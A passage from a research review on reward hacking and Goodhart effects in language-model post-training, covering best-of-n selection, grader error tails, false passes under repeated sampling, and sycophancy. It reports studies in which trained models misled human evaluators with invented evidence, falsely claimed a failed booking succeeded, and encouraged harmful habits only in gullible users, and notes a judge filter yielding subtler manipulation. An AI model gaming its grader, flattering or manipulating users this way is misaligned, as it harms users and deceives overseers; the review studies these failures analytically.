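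*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) provides a similar, more recent snapshot. A majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%; the rest were ties. A majority of four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. The annotators were not experts and the sample was small, but optimisation had clearly not passed the point where people saw a benefit.

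*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) comes closer to a curve. Two of its authors judged 200 examples drawn from every saved stage of one PPO run. Their judgments gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, compared with 68.5% from a model judge. This agreement suggests that the model judge was accurate on average. But the comparison pools all the stages, so it would not reveal whether the model judge scored the policy too low early in training and too high late. The run also used a method designed to prevent reward hacking, so there may have been little decline to detect.

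Choi and colleagues produced curves of human-rated quality for summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items, then predicted how the average human rating of the remaining items would change as they gave more weight to high-scoring ones. Including B reduced the prediction error, but B accounted for only 1 to 13% of the predicted gain, and its uncertainty interval often included zero. The curves also stay within 0.1 nats of the starting point. By comparison, choosing the better of two answers moves 0.19 nats away, and Gao and colleagues followed best-of-n to about 10 nats.

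## What does best-of-n selection find among a grader's highest scores?

Best-of-n sampling is a useful control for reinforcement learning because it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy cannot learn what its grader misses, so if the chosen answers get worse as n grows, selection alone is responsible. The control is imperfect because most chat models have already trained against some other grader, and habits from that training can still appear in the samples.

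### How far selection can move a policy

The KL formula for best-of-n comes from ranking answers. Let u be an answer's rank by proxy score among everything the policy might write, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n samples ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over winners:

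KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n for the winner. This gives about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000, so sixty times as many samples add only 4 nats.

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable as it was under the original policy. An exploit that appears in one answer in a million can therefore appear in at most 6% of the selected answers at n = 60,000, whereas reinforcement learning can make it appear in nearly all answers. So best-of-n reveals grader flaws that turn up in the policy's ordinary output, but can miss ones that training would find.

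Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning using the same graders. Reinforcement learning used far more KL, both to reach its best gold score and to decline from it. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that KL may come from changes to the answers that affect neither the grader's score nor the gold score, so a nat of KL does not measure the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

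The methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

This similarity shows that a decline like the one in reinforcement learning can occur without any learning about the grader. The two methods may still have found different bad answers, because policies with the same average scores can make different mistakes. The results also give only mixed support to Manheim and Garrabrant's account of causal errors, which implies that these errors should affect training more than selection. Training's larger early gap fits that prediction, but its higher peak does not.

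### Where the decline begins

A rare bad answer with a slightly inflated score is enough to make the true score rise and then fall as n grows. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a policy writes a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly but ranks the bad one highest.

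With these numbers, the average true score under best-of-n is 0.74 at n = 1 and 0.84 at n = 4. It then falls to 0.73 at n = 20 and 0.47 at n = 100, where best-of-n selects the bad answer 87% of the time. The example involves no training, and the grader's scores contain no randomness.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term *hacking threshold* for the point beyond which the true score falls. They argue that the true score under best-of-n either always moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, which would make the threshold easy to find.

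They state this for any bounded true score, which is too general. Suppose an answer is right if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a right answer 49% of the time at n = 1, 93% at n = 6, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by proving that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than the curve of true score against proxy rank. This guarantees at most one turn only if the curve of true score against proxy rank turns at most once.

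The threshold also depends on how many answers the grader misjudges. If its errors all lie in the 1% of answers it scores highest, they can affect the result only when at least one sample falls in that group. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 10% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 100. Such errors would barely change the grader's measured average accuracy, but they would decide most selections at n = 100.

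Softer selection reduces the damage by not always taking the top answer. In *soft best-of-n*, the chance of choosing an answer with proxy score r is proportional to e^(λr). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues show that λ is best when the proxy and true scores have zero covariance among the chosen answers. At larger λ, chosen answers with higher proxy scores tend to have lower true scores.

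To test this, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true score except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relation. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection achieved an expected true score 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where the true score rose and then fell, soft selection reached the peak without the later decline. In runs where the proxy conflicted with the true score throughout, ignoring the proxy worked best. Tuning λ requires true scores for a sample of answers, so the method can limit the harm from a known defect but cannot discover a defect without outside evidence.

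### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning usually limits optimisation with a KL penalty, and Kwa and colleagues study when this penalty protects the true score. If the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true score, and the true score is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true score grows without limit as the penalty weakens. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence and a true score close to its starting value.

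To construct such a policy, take all answers with a proxy score above some high threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average proxy score. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / q(t) ),

where q(t) is the original probability of a score above t. With heavy tails, −log q(t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose q(t) = 1/t³. To raise the average proxy score by 10 using answers above t = 10,000, the policy must give them a probability of 0.1%, which adds about 0.02 nats of KL divergence. If the scores had a standard normal distribution, the same change would add about 50,000 nats. A policy with almost no KL divergence has barely changed, so a light-tailed true score cannot improve much.

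Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them, which they expect to depend on the training dynamics. Because such policies exist, a small KL divergence doesn't prove safety. Gao and colleagues' experiments give a separate reason to doubt the KL penalty, since adding one affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping training early.

This construction doesn't work for best-of-n, which can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that if the proxy's tail falls off at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), the expected proxy score under best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). This bound rules out an unlimited proxy score at a small KL divergence, but the true score may not improve, because independent heavy-tailed errors can dominate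 selection at large n.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law, an especially heavy-tailed distribution. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Few graders are accurate enough for even best-of-100 by this standard, so it matters whether their errors have such heavy tails.

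### Are real graders' errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues scored random samples with two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. But random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that scored highly with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n could choose among more than a million answers. A stronger search might still find sequences that score higher.

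Gui and colleagues later tested the effects of selection directly. They used answers by four language models to questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming, with 32 answers per question. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 pairings of a task and a grader. For each pairing, the researchers compared the accuracy of the four top-scoring answers with the average accuracy of all 32.

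The top four were less accurate than average in six of the 65 pairings, all in programming. Choosing the best of 32 programs with InternLM2-7B was 17.1 percentage points less accurate than choosing at random. With Nemotron-340B, a far larger reward model, accuracy was 7.6 points lower than random choice. Eurus-7B improved accuracy slightly at n = 2, but by n = 32 accuracy had fallen 5.9 points from that peak.

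The reward model Starling 7B-alpha was among the six, with a loss of 16.5 points. Its scores looked roughly normal in Kwa and colleagues' test, although that test used chat text rather than programs. Independent noise, whatever its distribution, cannot make selected answers worse than randomly chosen ones, so Starling's errors on programs must depend on whether the program is correct. This supports Kwa and colleagues' suggestion that dependence between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, explains overoptimisation.

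Dependence between error and quality can do this even when the errors are normally distributed. Gui and colleagues prove that if error size varies with quality, strong selection converges on the quality level where the errors vary most. If the worst answers have the most variable scores, best-of-n eventually selects them. In one simulation of this kind, a grader that ranked 83% of pairs correctly still made results worse once n passed 32.

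Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe selection as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong answers have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

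n* = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) ).

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 lowers n* to about 7.

The researchers used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, the pattern that leads to a later decline. This is plausibly because wrong answers are more varied, so a grader gives some of them very low scores but fails to detect the errors in others. The variance is only indirect evidence, though, because it also reflects very low scores, which selection ignores.

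The two studies differ on how common this failure is. Gui and colleagues found it rare, but their pools of 32 answers were too small to rule out a decline at larger n. Yano and colleagues sampled many more answers and looked at individual problems, which revealed declines that an average would hide.

A developer could look for warning signs before choosing n. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating the tail of the proxy scores for each prompt and selecting less greedily where that tail suggests a risk. Gui and colleagues did not test that method, but in their data a simpler measure, the spread of the top scores, did not help predict where limiting n would improve accuracy. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well as the accuracy of the top-scoring answers did. In four of the six bad pairings, the grader ranked more than half of the pairs of answers incorrectly, so it was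 failing across the whole range of scores, not just at the top.

### What the highest-scoring bad answers look like

In the six programming failures, the highest-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more often had text outside the code block. They were also slightly more likely to run without a syntax error and to include a description of the function, but less likely to contain examples or assertions. These correlations do not establish which features the graders rewarded.

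Length bias is the best-known flaw of this kind. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers in other experiments, even where people would prefer short ones. Whether the bias matters under best-of-n depends on which answers the policy already writes. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.5 among those answers, and the proxy is their sum, with each measured in standard deviations. The proxy's correlation with quality is then 0.87, compared with 0.71 if independent noise of the same size replaced length, so the length bias would harm selection less than the noise would.

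However, longer answers are not always better, even among the answers a policy already produces. Gui and colleagues included a deliberately crude grader that rewarded verbosity, and its top-scoring answers were less accurate than average on all five tasks.

Length is not always the problem. In another of their experiments, the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy showed no clear decline when the model was given the question and answer in the usual format. When it was given only the answer, presented as if a user had written it, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6 points by n = 256. The winning answers were shorter, had fewer equations, and less often marked the final answer clearly. The decline disappeared when the researchers restored the usual format and hid only the question. Unfamiliar formatting therefore probably contributed,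 which would make this an extremal error even though the answers had not changed.

Best-of-n selection can expose a grader's flaws only if the policy's outputs trigger them. Eurus-7B favoured correct programs among those written by Llama-3-8B, but incorrect ones among those written by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five failing graders also improved selection for some policies and worsened it for others. A grader that is safe for one policy may therefore be unsafe for another, even if neither policy has adapted to it.

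Researchers can look for flaws more directly by writing bad answers themselves. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a bad one. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini made the bad ones by rewriting each good answer with a single type of flaw, such as invented authority or a missing step in the reasoning. The bad answers were almost exactly as long as the good ones, so a preference for length could not explain the results.

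Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs on average, but they did worst on different kinds of bad answer. When the bad answer left out appropriate caveats, the 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the good answer 21.4% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter FsfairX model 40% of the time. RM-Mistral did worst when the bad answer addressed a related but different question, choosing correctly in 45% of one set of such pairs.

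Larger graders were not reliably safer. A 3-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 82.8%, while the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model averaged 79.9%. The larger InternLM2 model beat the 1.8-billion-parameter version, which averaged 70.0%, but did worse on two of the three kinds of fake or unsupported authority.

A rate of 21.4% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the grader must be responding to something systematic. Liu and colleagues looked for it in the grader's internal representation of each answer, which these graders convert to a score with a weighted sum. For the weakest categories, they calculated the average difference between the representations of the bad and good answers in pairs where the grader had preferred the bad one, then reduced the weight on those differences. On new pairs from the targeted categories, the rate of correct preferences rose by an average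 of 21.1 percentage points across the eight graders.

This result passes the test of whether the errors concentrate in a few nameable flaws, so it is evidence against pure noise. Some of the concentration comes from the study's design, because the researchers had sorted the bad answers by type of flaw. But a correction learned from one set of pairs also worked on new pairs, which would not have happened if the errors had nothing in common.

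### Which regime do nameable flaws belong to?

The missing caveats look most like a causal error. In many ordinary conversations, an answer may sound confident because its author knows the subject, so a reward model can learn to favour confidence. Removing the caveats from a good legal answer makes it sound more confident but no more correct. Comparing the scores of each original and its rewrite therefore helps separate the effect of confidence from that of correctness.

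The same result could also be extremal Goodhart. If a grader was trained mostly on casual conversations, where caveats often add little, scoring direct answers higher may have been accurate there but failed in legal advice. An experimenter could test this by removing necessary caveats from answers to the kinds of questions common in its training data. If the grader still scored the edited answers higher, unfamiliar subject matter would not explain the result.

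The behaviour is not adversarial under either classification. Researchers instructed a model to write the benchmark's bad answers, so the benchmark shows what graders would accept, not what a policy would produce. Best-of-n would find the flaw only if the policy already omitted caveats in some samples. A policy could still exploit this weakness adversarially, because it could represent a simple rule such as "leave out the caveats" and apply it across many questions. Showing that a policy does so requires evidence from training.

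### Repeated attempts against an imperfect test

A test suite gives a pass or a fail, so it has no extreme scores to select. Repeated sampling can still fill the results with wrong answers. Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly with probability p, and the test accepts every right answer and a fraction ε of wrong ones. Among the answers that pass, the share of wrong ones is

(1 − p)ε / (p + (1 − p)ε).

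This does not depend on the number of attempts, but more attempts change which problems get a passing answer. For example, suppose ε is 2%, and the policy solves half of the problems in 50% of attempts and can never solve the rest. After one attempt, about 6% of passing answers are wrong. If the same policy keeps trying until something passes the same test, up to 100 attempts, a wrong answer passes on 87% of the problems it can't solve, and about 47% of all passing answers are wrong.

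*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed an automatic check and found a higher share of wrong answers on problems that had needed more attempts. Language model judges underestimated how many answers were wrong.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual grading of best-of-n results. Accuracy was lower under manual grading at every n tested, and wrongly accepted solutions were more common on harder benchmarks. They were also more common with general-purpose models than with models specialised in mathematics, as the formula would predict if the general-purpose models solve fewer of the problems.

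The same difficulty arises in code. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes work from 2024 showing that weak unit tests limit the accuracy of repeated sampling, and that the best number of attempts is often small. If a wrong program does more harm than no program, it makes sense to stop after several failed attempts at a problem, because a later pass is more likely to be false. A rising share of false passes in a coding experiment is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned to exploit its tests, unless the researchers hold the mix of solved problems constant.

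## Which regime explains sycophancy?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For example, a model may confirm a wrong sum, or abandon a correct answer because the user objects. Researchers also use the word more loosely, for flattery and for siding with users on matters of opinion.

Sycophancy is hard to assign to one Goodhart regime because the human judgements themselves may be flawed. If raters prefer answers that agree with a mistaken user, even a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would reproduce that preference. Because such a preference is systematic, regressional Goodhart is unlikely to be the main cause. It is harder to tell whether policies agree with users simply because training rewarded agreement, or because they represent what raters like and optimise for it.

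### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider a prompt that contains a false belief, and set A = 1 for answers that endorse the belief and A = 0 for the rest. Under a KL penalty, the ideal result of training is to multiply each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the proxy score and β grows as the penalty weakens. The share of sycophantic answers then changes by

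Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

calculated over the starting policy's answers. When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is about β·Cov(A, r). Sycophancy therefore rises if agreement and high scores go together among the answers the policy already writes. Because A has only two values,

Cov(A, r) = p(1 − p)(r̄₁ − r̄₀),

where p is the share of answers that agree, r̄₁ is their mean score and r̄₀ is the mean score of the others. The direction of the change depends only on which mean is higher. Its size also depends on p, so a policy that almost always corrects the user changes little at first.

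Under strong optimisation, the averages of e^(βr) matter instead, and a few very high scores can dominate them. Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with the user and score 1, while the other half correct the user. Nine in ten corrections score 0 and the rest score 3. Agreement has the higher mean score, 1 compared with 0.3, so weak optimisation favours it, and the share of sycophantic answers rises to 55% at β = 0.5. It then falls to 48% at β = 1 and 15% at β = 2, as the few corrections that score 3 come to dominate the average.

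For best-of-n, the change is n·Cov(A, uⁿ⁻¹), where u is an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1. In the same example, the winner is sycophantic if the sample contains at least one agreeing answer and no excellent correction. The probability of this is 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ, which is 50% at n = 1, 77% at n = 4, 44% at n = 16 and 4% at n = 64. If we swap the labels, so that a few of the agreeing answers are exceptionally persuasive, sycophancy falls to 23% at n = 4 and then rises to 96% at n = 64. A developer who tested only small n would wrongly conclude that selecting with the second grader reduces sycophancy.

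Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which a user had suggested an answer or challenged the model's. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. For each reward model, the answers written to support the user had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

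The researchers then split the prompts by the kind of answer the grader had favoured, and applied best-of-n to a different policy's answers. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where the grader had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

The best-of-n result is a weaker test than it may seem, because the same reward model divided the prompts and selected the answers. It mainly shows that a reward model's preference carries over from one policy's answers to another's. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge that the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles, so the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself.

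*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested amplification during training. The study trained a 3-billion-parameter policy 40 times with a language model judge as the grader, using pairs of rubrics in which one emphasised a value such as supportiveness and the other suppressed it. Some of the emphasising rubrics defined the value in terms of agreement. The one for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% with the suppressing ones, and it was higher with the emphasising rubric in all 20 pairs. The average difference had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10.

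The researchers chose these 20 values because judges were likely to reward sycophancy when applying them. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The experiment therefore shows that a policy learns whatever preference for agreement its grader has, but not how common such preferences are.

In both the theory and these experiments, sycophancy can rise without the policy modeling its rater. The formulas contain only the starting policy's probabilities and the grader's scores, and best-of-n sampling raises sycophancy without changing the policy. So a rise in sycophancy during training is not, by itself, evidence of adversarial Goodhart.

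### The case against human feedback

Researchers suspected early on that human feedback causes sycophancy. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) tested models by giving them a short biography of a user with stated views, then a question about politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's views. But according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 study also found this tendency in large pretrained models, and RLHF neither added to it nor removed it.

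*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) repeated the tests on Google's PaLM models. Agreement rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, also raised agreement. The test questions have no correct answer, so they measure agreement in general rather than whether a model endorses false beliefs.

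Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, also used factual questions, which they put to five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and looked for a cause in the preference data. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

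"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, then fitted a model that predicted the raters' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though the raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

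Another of their experiments used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates the preference for agreement, because the bare correction included no explanation. When the correction did include one, the preference model usually scored it above the sycophantic answer, though on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up and were not the people who held the misconceptions, so some of their errors may reflect ignorance rather than a preference for agreement.

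Optimisation against the same preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n, with n up to 32, made an early Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But sycophancy fell further when the same preference model selected answers after a prompt had asked for truthful ones. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored feedback to what the user liked. The results on repeated mistakes fit Manheim and Garrabrant's view that causal errors affect training more than selection. However, the two methods started from different models and used different prompts, which could also explain the difference.

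The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. This fits the view that training amplified a preference users already had. But it is a company's diagnosis of one update rather than a controlled comparison, and it does not show whether the model represented what users would overlook.

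### What raters prefer

Shapira and colleagues also derive which patterns in the ratings would make a reward model favour agreement. In the standard model of pairwise choice, a reward model that fits the raters perfectly has a mean gap, r̄₁ − r̄₀, equal to the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This gap can be negative even if raters usually choose agreement, so the share of comparisons that agreement wins is not enough to predict what training will do. Suppose 85% of agreeing answers beat corrections 70% of the time, and the other 15% are so absurd that they win only 0.5% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in about 60% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.07, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce sycophancy.

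Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how strongly the answers in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable answer in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had studied, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters across five countries.

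Much of this preference was legitimate, as the difference was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when the user's factual claim was correct. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt, because they may share its misconception. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in questions, answers and instructions to raters.

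These results suggest two ways a reward model could come to favor agreement with false claims. Some raters reward such agreement themselves, so even a perfect model of those raters would too. Others reward agreement mostly when the user is right, but a reward model trained on their choices may learn that agreement is good in general. Both are causal Goodhart, because agreement often accompanies quality but does not cause it. The second could also involve extremal Goodhart if the training comparisons contained few false claims. Adding more comparisons with false claims would help with the second but not the first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, so the relative importance of the two is unknown.

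### Training that makes raters err more often

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that training can exploit human weaknesses. It measured whether people accepted wrong answers in general, because its tasks did not involve a user's belief. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The proxy for the reading questions was a reward model trained either on Chatbot Arena votes or on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the proxy was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

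Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and proxy | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
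|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true score instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The harm therefore came from the flawed proxy rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

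Evaluators' comments showed that the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every one of the three to five tests an evaluator had written, though the models had never seen those tests. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict them.

A simpler explanation is that the evaluators' tests resembled the training tests. Evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, and training had removed programs that failed simple tests. As a made-up example, suppose evaluators wrongly approve 10% of programs with obvious errors and 80% of programs with subtle ones. If 30% of wrong programs have subtle errors, evaluators approve 31% of all wrong programs. If training raises that share to 55%, they approve 48.5%. This increase closely matches the measured rise and doesn't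 require the policy to represent an evaluator.

The five tests for separating the regimes do not rule out this explanation. The errors concentrate in techniques that people can name, which is evidence against pure noise. But the researchers compared models only before and after training, so there is no curve showing what happened in between. They also did not compare policies of different sizes within a task, or fix one weakness and check whether another appeared.

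There is no good evidence that the models represented their answers as wrong but likely to win approval. The researchers tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but this one did little better than chance on the RLHF model. This result is only weak evidence against such a representation, since a probe can miss knowledge that the model has. On balance, the experiment shows that training rewarded answers that benefited from the evaluators' weaknesses, but not that the models targeted those weaknesses.

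### Behaviour aimed at susceptible users

The clearest evidence of targeting comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit and rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to encourage the habit. In another, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to steer the user away from booking. These behaviours were almost absent before training and appeared within a few rounds.

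The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, by giving them background information that implied they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The other users' information implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave appropriately with the rest.

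This behavior is more specific than a general habit of agreeing. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from the 2% of users who are susceptible to it and −1 from everyone else. Encouraging everyone would average −0.96, so training would suppress it. A policy gains only if it can identify the susceptible users and encourage them alone. The model must therefore represent something that predicts which users will reward encouragement.

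That is part of evaluator modelling, but a conditional habit would produce the same behaviour. The susceptible users had recognisable descriptions, and training rewarded encouragement whenever one appeared, so the model could have learned to respond to those descriptions without representing approval as different from the user's interests. An experimenter could test this by describing a new kind of user who would reward a different harmful answer, and checking whether the model gave that answer before receiving any feedback from such users. A learned association between gullibility and encouragement would not be enough to make the model do so.

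The models' written reasoning does not settle the question either. When Williams and colleagues gave trained models a private space for reasoning, some of the text was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it justified the rewarded behaviour as good for the user. By contrast, the coding models that Beigi and colleagues studied often described their own exploits as incorrect. A model that has learned to represent harmful encouragement as helpful is not knowingly exploiting a flaw, but written reasoning can omit what a model represents.

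The researchers also tried to close the loophole by using a language model judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data. In some settings, this led to subtler manipulation. That resembles retargeting, but only a comparison with an untrained policy under the same judge could rule out ordinary reinforcement.

The experiment therefore comes closer to demonstrating adversarial Goodhart than the earlier evidence on sycophancy does, but it doesn't establish it. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy, so a low average sycophancy score would not rule out harm to a small group of users.

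### Sycophancy in current models

The rate of sycophancy now varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. Without added context, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The messages were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not describe ordinary conversations.

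Sycophancy no longer rises consistently with scale. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models held their positions better over several turns. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters and found that instruction tuning could make small models easier to talk out of a correct answer but usually made large ones more robust. The earlier finding that larger models agree more came from questions of opinion, where knowing more facts gives a model no reason to disagree with the user.

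The effect of post-training also depends on the behaviour. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each main stage of training. The table gives the range across the models.

| Behaviour | Pretrained | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
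| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Validates users or avoids challenging them | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, and the average increase in those four was 4.2 points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final training stage that used verifiable rewards. Raters' preference for agreement does not obviously explain that increase.

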